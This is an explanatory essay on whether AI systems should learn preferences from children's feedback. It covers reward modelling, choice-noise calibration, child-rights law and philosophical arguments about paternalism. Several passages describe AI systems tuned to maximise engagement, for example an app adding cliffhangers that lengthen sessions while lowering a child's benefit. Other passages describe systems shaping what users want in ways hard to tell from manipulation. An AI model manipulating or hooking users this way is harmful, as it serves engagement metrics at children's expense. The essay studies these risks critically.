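# Should AI systems learn preferences from children's feedback and corrections?

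## How a child's reactions can shape what a system aims at

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from people's reactions to it. Designers use it because what they want is often hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a polite robot or a helpful explanation, though most people can recognise one. The system estimates its objective, which is what its makers build or train it to achieve, from feedback. This feedback can be anything from a star rating to a facial expression. The methods work the same way whatever the person's age, and many users are children (under 18). Whether children's feedback should shape a system's objective is a question for psychologists, teachers and lawyers as much as for engineers.

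A six-year-old might press a red button each time a toy robot rolls too close, until it stops farther away. A reading tutor with a camera might detect a nine-year-old's frown after a hint and wait a little longer before giving the next one. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas describes how he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK. He does not say that he rated the answers or that they changed because of him, but a thumbs-up on the most soothing one would have been the kind of record developers use to train chatbots.

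*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The survey found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. According to NPR, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds and almost three-quarters of 13-year-olds in the United States had used a chatbot or AI companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

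### What each signal records

Robotics researchers have a fairly settled vocabulary for feedback. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, sort deliberate teaching into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations (ratings) and rankings. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, also cover signals that people give without meaning to teach, such as shows of emotion and attention. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to interpret all of these by treating each reaction as a choice among the things the person could have done. The system observes the reaction, but the designer usually has to assume what the alternatives were, and a wrong assumption leads the system to infer the wrong preference.

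A rating records that a child pressed a button at a certain moment, but the system has to infer what the child was reacting to. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught a wheeled robot called Nexi five behaviours using two buttons on a remote control, one worth +1 and the other −1. They had to assume that each press referred to what Nexi had been doing between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer and the robot perceived the situation differently, for instance when the robot's sensors had lost track of an object that the trainer could plainly see. The trainer was the paper's first author, so a six-year-old is unlikely to do better. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a child approves because, as Akalin and Loutfi note, people give more reward than punishment and give less feedback of any kind as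 they get bored or tired.

A correction tells the system that an action was wrong, or what to do instead. The system records the intervention itself, such as a child pushing a robot's arm aside or typing "no, the other one", and the designer has to guess how broadly the lesson applies. In the method that Jeon and colleagues describe, a push at one point bends the robot's whole planned path smoothly around that point, and the program treats the bent path as the one the person wanted. On this view, switching the robot off is also informative, because it implies that the person preferred the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. Baraka and colleagues point out that corrections depend on a teacher who can identify the error. A child can often identify a toy's errors, but not yet a tutoring system's, because she is still learning the subject.

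A demonstration records what a child did to show the system how to do something. To infer a preference from it, the designer must assume that the child chose those actions from all the possible ones and was able to carry them out. A seven-year-old's wobbly letter "g" is evidence of how well she controls her fingers as well as how she wants the letter to look.

Facial expressions appeal to designers because the child makes no extra effort, but using them requires two inferences. Software must infer a feeling from the facial movements a camera records, then infer what caused the feeling, which may be the tutor's hint or a brother at the door. Akalin and Loutfi add that social signals do not change suddenly, which slows down learning.

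Time spent is the easiest signal to collect and the easiest to misread. Designers who treat it as a sign of liking are making an assumption that is shaky for AI. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which gives more of the Common Sense Media results, reports that 47% of teenagers use AI at least weekly in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot". Among users aged 9 to 12, the figure is 15%. AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey of 1,211 young people. Part of the gap may be harmless, since people can find a tool such as a search engine useful without loving it. But if a tutor's designers count minutes as approval, the tutor can't distinguish an absorbed child from a stuck one.

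### From choices to a reward model

A reward model is a learned function that scores a system's actions by how much people will probably approve of them. The robot Nexi had about the simplest kind. Its program took in two measurements, the distance and angle to an object on the floor, and could make the robot turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. For each action, it stored past situations with the rewards people had given by pressing buttons. In a new situation, it looked up the most similar stored ones, averaged their rewards, and chose the action with the highest predicted score. As it stored more cases, it averaged over more of them, so one mistaken press counted for less. Changing only the button presses was enough to teach the robot to approach the object, turn its back on it, or stop about two feet short, the distance people keep in conversation.

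Chatbots need something more general, because no one can rate every possible reply, and because one person's four stars are another's three. The most common remedy is to ask for comparisons. The system produces two replies to the same question and a person picks one. Researchers then describe the pick with a model of noisy choice:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)) / β))

Here a and b are the two options, and P(a over b) is the probability that the person picks a. The scores r(a) and r(b) represent how much the person really prefers each option, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. Choice noise, β, is how far the person's choices depart at random from their preferences. The person almost always picks the higher-scoring option when β is near zero, but is about equally likely to pick either one when β is very large.

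The formula follows from an assumption that Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, state for any number of options: people pick each one with a probability proportional to exp(value/β). With only two options, the probability of a is exp(r(a)/β) divided by the sum of exp(r(a)/β) and exp(r(b)/β), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(a)/β) gives the expression above. (Several papers, that of Jeon and colleagues among them, multiply by β where Milli and colleagues divide, so that a high β there means a careful chooser.)

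Suppose a child's true score is 2 for a tutor's short explanation and 1 for its long one. She picks the short one 98% of the time if β is 0.25, 73% if β is 1, and 56% if β is 4.

Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation, working out scores from picks. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), describes the usual recipe, in which β is 1. The developer takes a language model and adds a final layer that outputs a single score for a question and a reply. For each recorded comparison, the formula gives the probability of the pick the person made, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the penalty. Suppose the model currently scores the short explanation one point above the long one. If the child picks the short one, the penalty is 0.31; if she picks the long one, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.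 This raises the scores of chosen replies and lowers those of rejected ones, and the picks it rated least likely change the scores most. If children choose the short explanation in 73 of 100 comparisons, the scores settle about one point apart.

The finished reward model then replaces the people who made the picks. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes replies that score better than expected more likely in future and the rest less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the chatbot, since large updates can make training unstable. The children never see most of the replies that the reward model scores, so any mistake it makes about their taste affects replies that no child has judged. In the textbook case that Xiao and Zhu describe, experts choose on grounds such as clarity,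 relevance and accuracy, but a child who taps the nicer of two replies is not following such instructions.

Comparisons alone cannot reveal the noise level, β, because the formula uses only the score gap divided by β. A child who picks the short explanation 60 times in 100 may like it slightly better and choose carefully, or like it much better and tap carelessly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a calibration test in which people gave feedback towards a goal the experimenters already knew, five times for each of four goals. They then estimated β from the mistakes. In simulated navigation tasks with very noisy feedback, a system using the measured β learned the right goal much better than one using the default value. The advantage held when the simulated people had systematic biases as well as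 random errors.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting β too low does more harm than setting it too high. Suppose the child with a true gap of one point slips once and picks the long explanation. A system that assumes β is 1 gives this slip a 27% chance and barely revises its estimate. If it assumes β is 0.1, it gives the same slip a chance of about 1 in 22,000 and all but rules out the true scores after that single choice. They advise anyone without a good estimate to err toward assuming too much noise. They also found that comparisons carry more information than demonstrations when people are very erratic. Their paper is not about children, but the calibration test would be easy enough to adapt. A designer could ask a child to steer a toy to a red square and count the misses.

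*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes criticisms of the choice model and reviews alternatives. The model is still commonly used. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

### One child, every user, or a repair list

A company that "learns from children's feedback" could be doing any of three things, and people who argue about the subject often mistakenly treat them as one.

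Personalisation changes a system's behaviour for one child without changing it for other users. Akalin and Loutfi count this among the main advantages of reward-based learning in social robots, because the robot can have a separate policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each person. A toy that has learned to keep its distance from one six-year-old can still roll right up to her sister, who likes it. If the six-year-old's feedback was careless, the resulting behaviour affects her rather than her sister.

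Shared training uses one child's data to change a model that many people use. The standard reward model takes in a question and a reply but not who is asking, so it can't distinguish disagreement between children from noise. Suppose 80 children in 100 prefer an explanation dressed up as a game and the other 20 want it plain. The fitted reward gap is 1.39 points in favour of the game (with β at 1), the same as if all 100 children liked the game and tapped the wrong button one time in five. The system then learns to favour the game for everybody, including the 20 who turned it down. In a large pool of data, a preference that most children share has a strong effect, whether or not it is good for them, while one child's mistake has very little.

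Feedback can also be used to find faults without training any part of the system towards the child's approval. For example, when a child marks an arithmetic explanation as wrong, an employee can check the working, find a dropped minus sign and correct it. The child's feedback prompts the check, but the employee uses arithmetic to decide what needs correcting. However, a company can easily start optimising for children's approval, slowly and by hand, if it tries ten versions of a tutor every month and keeps whichever draws the fewest complaints.

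### What the feedback is supposed to be evidence of

Even with perfect data from a perfectly calibrated child, designers would still have to decide what the system should estimate. The simplest option is the child's revealed preference, which is the economists' term for a preference inferred from choices. The simplest system based on it does whatever the child says. Milli and colleagues prove that if a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot can serve that person's own preferences better by inferring them from the orders and acting on them than by obeying every time. In one of their examples, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may do better to obey.

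Correcting for mistakes of this sort recovers what the child prefers now, but not what the child would choose if informed, because β covers random slips and ignorance may not be random. Suppose a girl always picks the tutor that gives her the answer, without knowing that she will be lost in the test. Because her choices are so consistent, a reward model fitted to them gives answer-giving a high score, and more data reinforces that score. Milli and colleagues assume that the person already knows what is worth wanting and only the robot has to learn it. To estimate an informed choice, a designer would need other evidence, for example from explaining the consequences to the girl and asking again, or from asking her after the test.

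The last target is what is good for the child. It is paternalistic, because others set it for the child's good, whatever the child now prefers. For a tutor, it might be what the girl can do unaided a month later. Her reactions can still count as evidence, since a child in tears is probably not learning much, but they no longer define success. The three targets can differ, as when a student keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance the night before an exam because he wants comfort. If he were told how little it would do for his marks, he might choose practice questions, and the best thing for him might be to go to bed. Philosophers disagree about which of these targets should count, and so do people who design for children.

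There are four positions in the practical dispute. One is that children should help set the objectives of the systems they use. Another is that adults should set the objective for the child's good, even against the child's present wishes. A third, stricter position is that children's reactions should be kept out of training. The fourth is that a child's say should grow with age and vary by subject. For example, a six-year-old might decide how close a toy comes to her, while her parents and teachers decide what a tutor should aim to do.

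## The view that children should help set the objective

Most people who hold this view work in children's rights, education or design. They want children to influence what a system is for as well as how it looks. Their arguments rest on what adults owe children, what children know, and how children learn to choose. Campaigners often treat these arguments as one, although the three support quite different uses of a child's feedback.

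### What adults owe children

The legal argument rests on the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a 1989 treaty that every UN member state except the United States has ratified. Article 12 gives a child who can form views the right to express them freely in all matters that affect her, and requires governments to ensure that those views get "due weight" according to her age and maturity. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding the child, provided that the guidance fits her "evolving capacities", the principle that a child's say should grow with her understanding.

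The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, interprets its articles in "general comments" that carry authority but do not bind governments as the treaty does. *General comment No. 12* (2009) reads Article 12 broadly. It tells governments to presume that a child can form a view, instead of making her prove it, and discourages setting a minimum age. It counts play, drawing, body language and facial expressions as ways very young children show what they prefer. A child must understand a matter well enough to form a view on it, but she need not know everything about it. A six-year-old who has never heard of machine learning can therefore have a view on whether a toy should follow her around the house.

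After consulting 709 children in 28 countries, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child said in *General comment No. 25* (2021) that governments should ensure that digital companies actively engage with children and give their views due consideration when developing products. In the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), the Committee, UNICEF, the UN's telecommunication agency (ITU) and other bodies urged "meaningful and safe participation" by a diverse group of children in the design, development, deployment and review of AI models.

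UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, has asked for much the same since its draft *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020). The third version, *Guidance on AI and children* (2025), lists "inclusion of and for children" among ten requirements for governments and companies. It draws on a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries.

Companies seem unsure how to involve children. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes a workshop in Geneva that July with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. The participants agreed that children's voices mattered. They did not know whether children should take part in testing, when to consult them, or whether it would be safer to ask caregivers or use synthetic (computer-generated) data instead. Under the rights argument, synthetic data cannot replace children's own input, however accurate it is, because the right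 to be heard belongs to actual children.

### What children know

A mother watching her son use a tutoring program can see that he is quiet, but only he knows whether he is absorbed, bored, lost, or afraid of getting another answer wrong. World Vision's *If AI is shaping children's futures* argues more generally that if good decisions need the people with the most knowledge and experience, children should help make decisions about technology they use every day.

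Children know about some things that adults rarely see. 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries. Of these, 14% used AI to talk about their feelings, and 10% used it to find help when they felt unsafe, scared or uncomfortable. Having nobody to talk to after a bad experience with AI was among the main worries chosen by 12%. A developer who asked only parents and teachers could easily miss this. Children also raise subjects that researchers were not focusing on. Özkul and Vosloo (2025), in *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI*, report that AI came up in all seven countries where UNICEF consulted children about their digital lives, although it was not a specific focus.

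A child may know how something felt without knowing what caused it. For example, a girl may be right that an app makes her miserable but not know which part of it does. In the 5Rights survey, 52% of children said they used AI through social media, but the true figure is probably much higher, according to the report, because many children don't realise that algorithms choose what they see.

People who want adults to set the objective can accept nearly all of this argument. What children know is a good reason to consult them, but not usually a reason to let them decide. A doctor, for example, asks a child where it hurts without letting her choose the treatment. The argument supports letting children help set the objective only where their feelings are most of what matters. If a toy is meant to be pleasant company and poses no danger up close, a child who says it comes too close has more or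 less settled how far away it should stay. But a child's annoyance is only part of what determines whether a tutor should give fewer hints.

### Learning to choose by choosing

The argument from agency concerns the effect on the child. *Growing with Rights* (2026), from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, treats listening to children as part of how they develop and warns that overprotection can silence and disempower them. A nine-year-old might set her reading tutor to give hints immediately, find that she can't manage the same words on paper, and then set it to wait before helping. She has then learned something about hints and about how she behaves when help is available. She would learn neither if the setting did nothing or an adult quietly changed it back.

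The evidence for this view is weaker than the argument for it. In the consultations for *Growing with Rights*, children associated adults' trust and willingness to listen with greater confidence and motivation, but adults may also give more choices to children who are already confident.

If the argument is right, it also counts against preference learning that children don't notice. Suppose a tutor lengthens its stories because a girl spent ten extra minutes with it one day. Her behaviour has changed what the tutor does, but she has had no practice in choosing, because she doesn't know she chose anything. To support her agency, the tutor would have to tell her what it was about to change and let her refuse.

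In the 1970s, a few American writers took the case for children's choices much further. John Holt, a former schoolteacher, proposed in *Escape from Childhood* (1974) that young people of any age should be able to take up the rights and duties of adult citizens if they wanted them, including voting, working for pay and directing their own education. In *Birthrights* (1974), the psychologist Richard Farson put self-determination first among children's rights. He also included a right to "responsive design", because he thought a world built to adult measurements kept children dependent.

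In *Equal Rights for Children* (1980), the philosopher Howard Cohen answered the objection that young children lack the capacities these rights require. He argued that adults lack capacities too, and borrow them from other people. Someone who can't understand a contract hires a lawyer and still decides whether to sign. A child could likewise have an agent who explained her options and helped her act on her choice. By this reasoning, a ten-year-old could choose an AI tutor's objective after an adviser had explained the likely disadvantages of each option.

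Borrowing an adviser's abilities works less well when the child lacks judgement. An adult who ignores her lawyer usually has some idea of what losing a house would mean, but a warning that she will "fall behind in algebra" may mean nothing to a ten-year-old. If the adviser may refuse to carry out a bad choice, he is acting as her guardian, which is the arrangement Cohen wanted to replace. If he must carry it out, she can seriously harm herself even when his advice is excellent.

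Moderate holders of the view do not go nearly this far. UNICEF Innocenti calls children's growing part in decisions "emancipatory" but says the word does not mean legal emancipation. On its account, adults keep deciding until a child has enough capacity to exercise the particular right herself. Moderates want children to have a share in setting the objective, but disagree about how that share should vary with age.

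### How children have taken part in design

Allison Druin, who led design teams of children and adults at the University of Maryland, distinguished four roles children can have in designing technology. They can be users, whom adults watch using existing technology; testers, who try prototypes; informants, who advise when designers ask; or design partners, who belong to the team throughout and have an equal stake in the result. In Druin's teams, children aged roughly 7 to 11 met regularly with the adults, wrote their likes and dislikes on sticky notes, and built rough models from craft materials. One team produced PETS, a robot animal that acted out stories written by children. Druin's group also worked with children on the International Children's Digital Library, an online collection where children can look for books by cover colour.

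Children did change these products, but under unusual conditions. A handful of children worked for months with adults who had agreed to take them seriously. When a child said something was boring, an adult could ask her why. A company with a million young users can't put them all on a design team, and the few it picks may differ from the rest.

Laura Lundy, a professor of children's rights in Belfast, developed a model for testing whether such an exercise is meaningful. In *'Voice' is not enough* (2007), she objected that popular phrases such as "pupil voice" understate what Article 12 requires. The EU Children's Participation Platform's *The Lundy model of child participation* (2024) sets out the model's four elements in order: space (a safe opportunity to form and express views), voice (help in expressing them), audience (someone with a responsibility to listen) and influence (adults who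 are ready to act on what they hear where appropriate).

Few software companies write to children about what happened to their complaints, but courts offer one example of how to do this. Slaw's *Meaningful Participation of Children and Youth in Justice* (2026) notes that some judges write their decisions as letters to the child, explaining what they understood the child's views to be and how they took them into account. A judge can do this even when the decision goes against the child.

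Recent consultations on AI have been good at gathering views. Children's Parliament, a Scottish charity, worked with the Scottish AI Alliance and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to consult 100 children at four Scottish schools over two years. Children's Parliament's *Calls to Action* sets out the changes the children wanted. For a later phase, the organisers looked for partners with AI projects under way. According to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Children & AI*, these partners had to commit to taking the children's ideas forward "where possible", which gives them a lot of discretion over which ideas to use.

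The Turing Institute and Queen Mary University of London then held a Children's AI Summit in February 2025. AIhub's *The Children's AI Summit* (2025) reports that around 150 children from across the UK attended, and Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary University host world's first Children's AI summit* (2025) gives their ages as 8 to 18. The organisers drafted a manifesto from ideas children had sent in beforehand and refined it with those who attended. ProFuturo's *Children's Voices in AI Development* quotes the manifesto's message to politicians: "You draft the laws, but we will bear the cost."

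The clearest changes from this kind of work are in documents. Child Rights Connect's *Adopted General Comment No. 25 of the UN Committee* describes a submission that drew on more than 35 children aged 13 to 18 from 15 countries, and reports that the Committee included some of its key points in the final text. The Scottish project produced calls to action, and the London summit produced a manifesto. Neither is a change in how an AI product behaves, and companies remain free to acknowledge the children's input without acting on it.

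Aitken and Briggs, two researchers at the Turing Institute, want to equip children to be a "critical public" that holds AI systems and their developers to account (*Engaging children with AI ethics*, 2022). A critical public can tell a company that its product should not exist, an option that a rating scale rarely offers.

### From being heard to being optimised

The Committee's conditions make it hard to accept that a company fulfils any right children have to influence its chatbot by training it on their reactions, even if the training gives them influence.

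Article 12 requires states to give weight to children's views, which implies that other considerations matter too. The Convention also makes the child's best interests, meaning her welfare and rights, a primary consideration. A judge may listen carefully to a boy who wants to live with his father and still decide that he should live with his mother. By contrast, an AI tutor trained only to increase children's approval has no other consideration to weigh against that approval.

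A designer could try to build due weight into the training by scoring each version of a tutor as

score = w × approval + (1 − w) × learning

where w is the weight on children's approval, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a game-like version gets 9 out of 10 for approval and 4 for learning, while a plain one gets 6 and 8. With w at 0.3, the plain version wins by 7.4 to 5.5. With w at 0.8, the game wins by 8.0 to 6.4. The lead changes hands at about 0.57. Article 12 supplies no value for w, so whoever chooses it, along with the test that stands for "learning", has done much of the work of setting the objective. The children whose approval goes into the formula have had no say in either.

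A recorded reaction may also not be a view. In *General comment No. 12*, the Committee insists that expressing a view is a choice, not an obligation. The child must be free of pressure and manipulation, and the adults responsible must tell her about the options, the likely consequences and the conditions under which they will ask her. A frown that a camera picks up during a spelling exercise meets none of these requirements, and neither does the length of a session. A thumbs-up is closer, since the child meant to press it, but she probably meant "good answer" and may not know that she was helping to change the answers other children get. The red button that makes a toy robot back away comes closest, because she presses it on purpose, sees what happens and can press it again.

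The UN documents that call for children's participation also warn against methods that would make it effortless. In *General comment No. 25*, the Committee says that consulting children must not lead to undue monitoring or data collection. It encourages governments to prohibit practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, such as emotional analytics, which infers feelings from data. In the joint statement, ITU and its co-signatories call for protection against the use of children's data to train AI without consent, and a few paragraphs later they call for children to take part in developing AI.

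Children's stated preferences can conflict with what an AI system would infer from their behaviour. In the 5Rights Foundation survey, 53% said AI should never be designed to manipulate children or make them addicted, and 53% said it should never collect private data. The young people who helped write the recommendations wanted fewer features that encourage excessive use. A system trained to lengthen sessions would do the opposite, using behavioural data from some of the same children. The survey has limits, since every question was multiple choice and children were not in the middle of a game when they answered questions about addiction. Still, if the two kinds of evidence disagree, Article 12 favours the answers children chose to give.

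Supporters of this view can reasonably argue that designers should also heed children who can't fill in a survey. The 5Rights respondents were at least 10 years old, and the summit's participants were at least 8. Toddlers and children who do not speak may be able to object only through facial expressions and body language, and the Committee expressly tells governments to respect those forms of communication. If designers considered only words, they would exclude the children who most need someone to notice them.

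This shows that a robot should stop when a toddler flinches, but not that the company should store a record of the flinch and train a model on it. A good carer who sees a child turn away also tries to find out why, by moving the toy or offering another one, and accepts that her first guess may be wrong. A robot could do something similar for that child at that moment, with an adult nearby, and keep no record.

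Supporters of this view also point out that leaving children out would not make a system neutral. Chatbots learn from the people who rate their replies, and if none of those people are children, the chatbots learn adults' tastes. The Committee similarly observes that the digital environment was not originally designed for children. This argument is a strong reason to ask children what they want, but a weak reason to watch them while they play.

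Supporters' best reply is that developers should help children turn their reactions into considered views. A toy could explain in plain words what its button changes, ask before adopting a new habit, and let the child undo it. This would suit personalisation, where the child can see the result herself. For shared training, a company could bring together a varied group of children, explain a tutor's possible aims and the drawbacks of each, and let them debate how much enjoyment should count. Children who want every lesson to be a game would then hear from those who hate the idea. Afterwards, the company could write to the children to explain what it did and why.

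## The view that adults should set the objective for the child's good

Many people think parents should choose a child's bedtime but would never let an official choose an adult's. Those who want adults to set the objective for a child's AI system rely on this distinction. People justify treating children differently in several ways, and each would give an AI tutor a different objective.

### Why liberals make an exception for children

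John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel people only to prevent harm to others. He thought a person's own good could justify persuading or pleading with them, but never forcing them. Mill excluded children from this principle because he thought people who still need looking after must also be protected from their own actions.

His argument has roughly three premises. Liberty matters because it serves people's lasting interests as beings who can improve. It serves those interests only once people can learn from free and equal discussion. Children cannot yet do this, or cannot do it well enough. He concludes that adults may overrule children for the sake of their improvement. An AI tutor designed on this basis would optimise the child's improvement, and above all her ability to be guided by reasons, because once she has that ability adults are no longer justified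 in overruling her for her own good. An AI companion would need to leave a lonely boy better at dealing with other people, as well as less lonely that evening.

In the same paragraph Mill, who had spent his career at the East India Company, used the argument to defend despotism over "barbarians", provided that the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. This suggests that people in power can judge others immature when it suits them. The proviso is still worth keeping, since it would require a company to show that its tutor improves children, however good its intentions. Mill accepted the legal age of adulthood as the boundary, but his reason seems to stop applying earlier, since most 15-year-olds can follow an argument about homework.

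The philosopher Tamar Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, asked what could make it acceptable to treat someone as if her life were not quite her own to lead. Her *Childhood and Personhood* (2003) rejects the usual answer, that children choose badly, as the basic justification, because adults choose badly too and nobody may force help on them for that reason. Howard Cohen's case for giving children advisers instead of guardians starts from the same point.

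Schapiro's own answer is that children cannot yet make choices, good or bad, that are fully theirs. She compares a child to a severely depressed friend who sets out to quit a job she normally enjoys. If the illness has taken over the friend's judgement, she is no longer herself, so someone who stops her is not straightforwardly overruling *her*. Childhood is not an illness, but Schapiro thinks a child is similarly not yet herself.

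Schapiro argues that overruling a choice wrongs a person if the choice carries her own authority, which it does only if she has a settled standpoint from which to accept or reject her impulses. A child is still building that standpoint, so adults who overrule her do not wrong her as they would wrong an adult. Schapiro adds that rule by adults is better for a child than rule by impulse only if the adults protect her interests and help her learn to govern herself.

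A tutor designed to meet that condition would aim for the child's self-government as well as her knowledge. It would explain why it insisted on fractions and hand over decisions as she became able to make them. Managing her skilfully would not be enough, since Schapiro rejects adult rule that is kind but infantilising. PLATO, an American organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, summarises Schapiro's 1999 paper in *What is a child*. According to the summary, Schapiro thinks children develop a voice of their own partly through play, by "trying on" selves. A companion toy might therefore let a girl be a pirate one day and a judge the next, rather than settle on whichever character kept her talking longest. The summary's writer doubts, reasonably, that people become unified, reflective agents at the ages when everyone else stops calling them children.

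Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust for the adult she will become. A small child cannot yet exercise rights such as choosing her religion or work, but other people can violate them in advance. In his example, someone who cut off a baby's legs would violate its future right to walk down the pavement. Feinberg concluded that adults must keep such choices open until the child can make them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) notes that the trustee protects these rights partly against the child herself.

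On this argument, an AI tutor should maximise the range of lives a child could later choose. It might let a nine-year-old drop pottery but insist that she continue with arithmetic, since giving up arithmetic at that age closes off more careers. An AI companion should avoid steering a six-year-old towards a particular religion or brand of trainers.

Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), objects that Feinberg's conclusion does not follow. It will be wrong to make certain choices for the girl once she is autonomous, but that does not show it is wrong to make them now. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what he decides at the time. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. The example of the baby is also misleading, because cutting off its legs injures it while it is still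 a baby.

Millum also asks how many of a child's options must stay open. Feinberg once wrote of sending children into adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible", but no tutor can manage that, because an hour spent on violin can't be spent on Mandarin. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg ask only for a reasonable range of options. Someone must then decide which options are reasonable, and Millum finds no method for this in Feinberg. An engineer who wanted to maximise a child's open options would have to list and weight them, and in doing so she would be deciding what is good for children.

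### Why economists defer to choices, and when they stop

Economists usually start with what people choose. Bernheim defends this practice by arguing that measuring well-being directly and inferring it from choices both run into serious conceptual difficulties. Deferring to people's choices also makes it harder for officials to present their own tastes as everyone else's welfare.

Few economists defer to every choice. John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants must be the final test of what is good for him, but he distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. He also held that society should not satisfy preferences that come from malice or envy, even when those preferences are true ones.

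Harsanyi's filter works fairly well for a smoker who does not know the risks, but it is stranger when applied to a child. A nine-year-old who knew every relevant fact and always reasoned with the greatest care would not be much like a real nine-year-old, and nobody knows whether she would still want the same things.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to rely on choices without guessing at what lies behind them. They rank one option above a second only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a boy picks spelling over fractions when he plans his week on Sunday, but fractions over spelling on Wednesday. Some would trust the Sunday choice because he made it calmly, others the Wednesday one because he knew by then what the work felt like. Bernheim and Rangel think his choices cannot settle which one to trust, so they rank neither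 subject above the other. Asking him which choice he would rather follow doesn't settle it either, because his answer is another choice.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow economists to discard a choice if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, even though they don't want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would treat such a choice as suspect and go by what the same people do when they are paying attention to the traffic.

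They add that one might regard young children's decisions as inherently suspect. In that case, they suggest using instead the choices of people who resemble the child, for instance in what they enjoy, but who make sound decisions. So even a framework designed to avoid overruling people's choices leaves room for adults to decide for the child. Since nobody has both a nine-year-old's tastes and an adult's judgement, whoever picks the substitute also has a good deal of power.

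### From choices to engagement

Developers of online platforms often make the same assumption as economists, but without their exceptions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these developers to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to think the guest wanted more.

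Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reaches for the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a patient self, which weighs up whether to stay. They treat the patient self's preferences as the real ones. The user's expected benefit from a session, and its expected length in items, are

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

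Here v is the average value of an item while the user still has something to gain, and W is the value of what she would otherwise be doing. After each item, q is the probability that she still has something to gain, and p, called "moreishness", is the probability that impulse carries her on to the next item regardless.

In a reading app with v at 2, W at 1, q at 0.9 and p at 0, a girl reads ten stories a session on average, for a benefit of 10. The developers change the app and her average rises to 14. If they made the stories richer, raising q to about 0.93, her benefit rises to 14. If they added cliffhangers, raising p to 0.8, her benefit falls to 6. The developers see an average of 14 stories in both cases. They could keep adding cliffhangers until she averaged 20 stories a session and her benefit was zero. With a few more, she would stop opening the app.

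The platform in this model already wants its users to be happy, so better motives would not solve the problem. Banning cliffhangers might not either, because a story that is hard to put down can also be a better story. Kleinberg and colleagues did not model children, and two of their assumptions fit children badly. They assume that users stay away from an app that does them no good, but a child cannot do that if her school has assigned it. They also assume that each user already has a patient self for the app to serve, whereas a child is still developing one if Schapiro is right.

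Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects, instead of satisfying anyone's preferences. They think developers partly do this already. People who rate a chatbot's replies are usually judging whether each reply is helpful or harmless, and the developer uses those judgements to teach the system a standard. On this approach, an AI tutor should meet the standards for a good tutor, and the child's enjoyment is only one of those standards.

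Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as solving maths homework, where people can readily trade correctness against length. But a tutor that works with a girl for three years may change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through their interactions with AI systems, so developers who check only whether a system satisfies preferences cannot tell one that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. A good tutor still has to influence some of a child's preferences, as teachers do when they try to make pupils like reading. Someone has to decide which influences are good, and they cannot judge by the child's resulting preferences, because a successful manipulator would also leave her satisfied.

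Adults also finish the crisps, misjudge traffic and come to like what they are used to, so anyone who distrusts a child's engagement for these reasons should distrust an adult's as well. Children do have a less settled standpoint and less power to leave, and they live longest with the results, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Francis Schrag, in *Child in the Moral Order* (1977), pointed out that philosophers since Locke and Kant have tended to assume that differences among adults are trivial beside the difference between adults and children. If poor judgement is the justification for overruling people, it applies to some adults and does not apply to some 16-year-olds.

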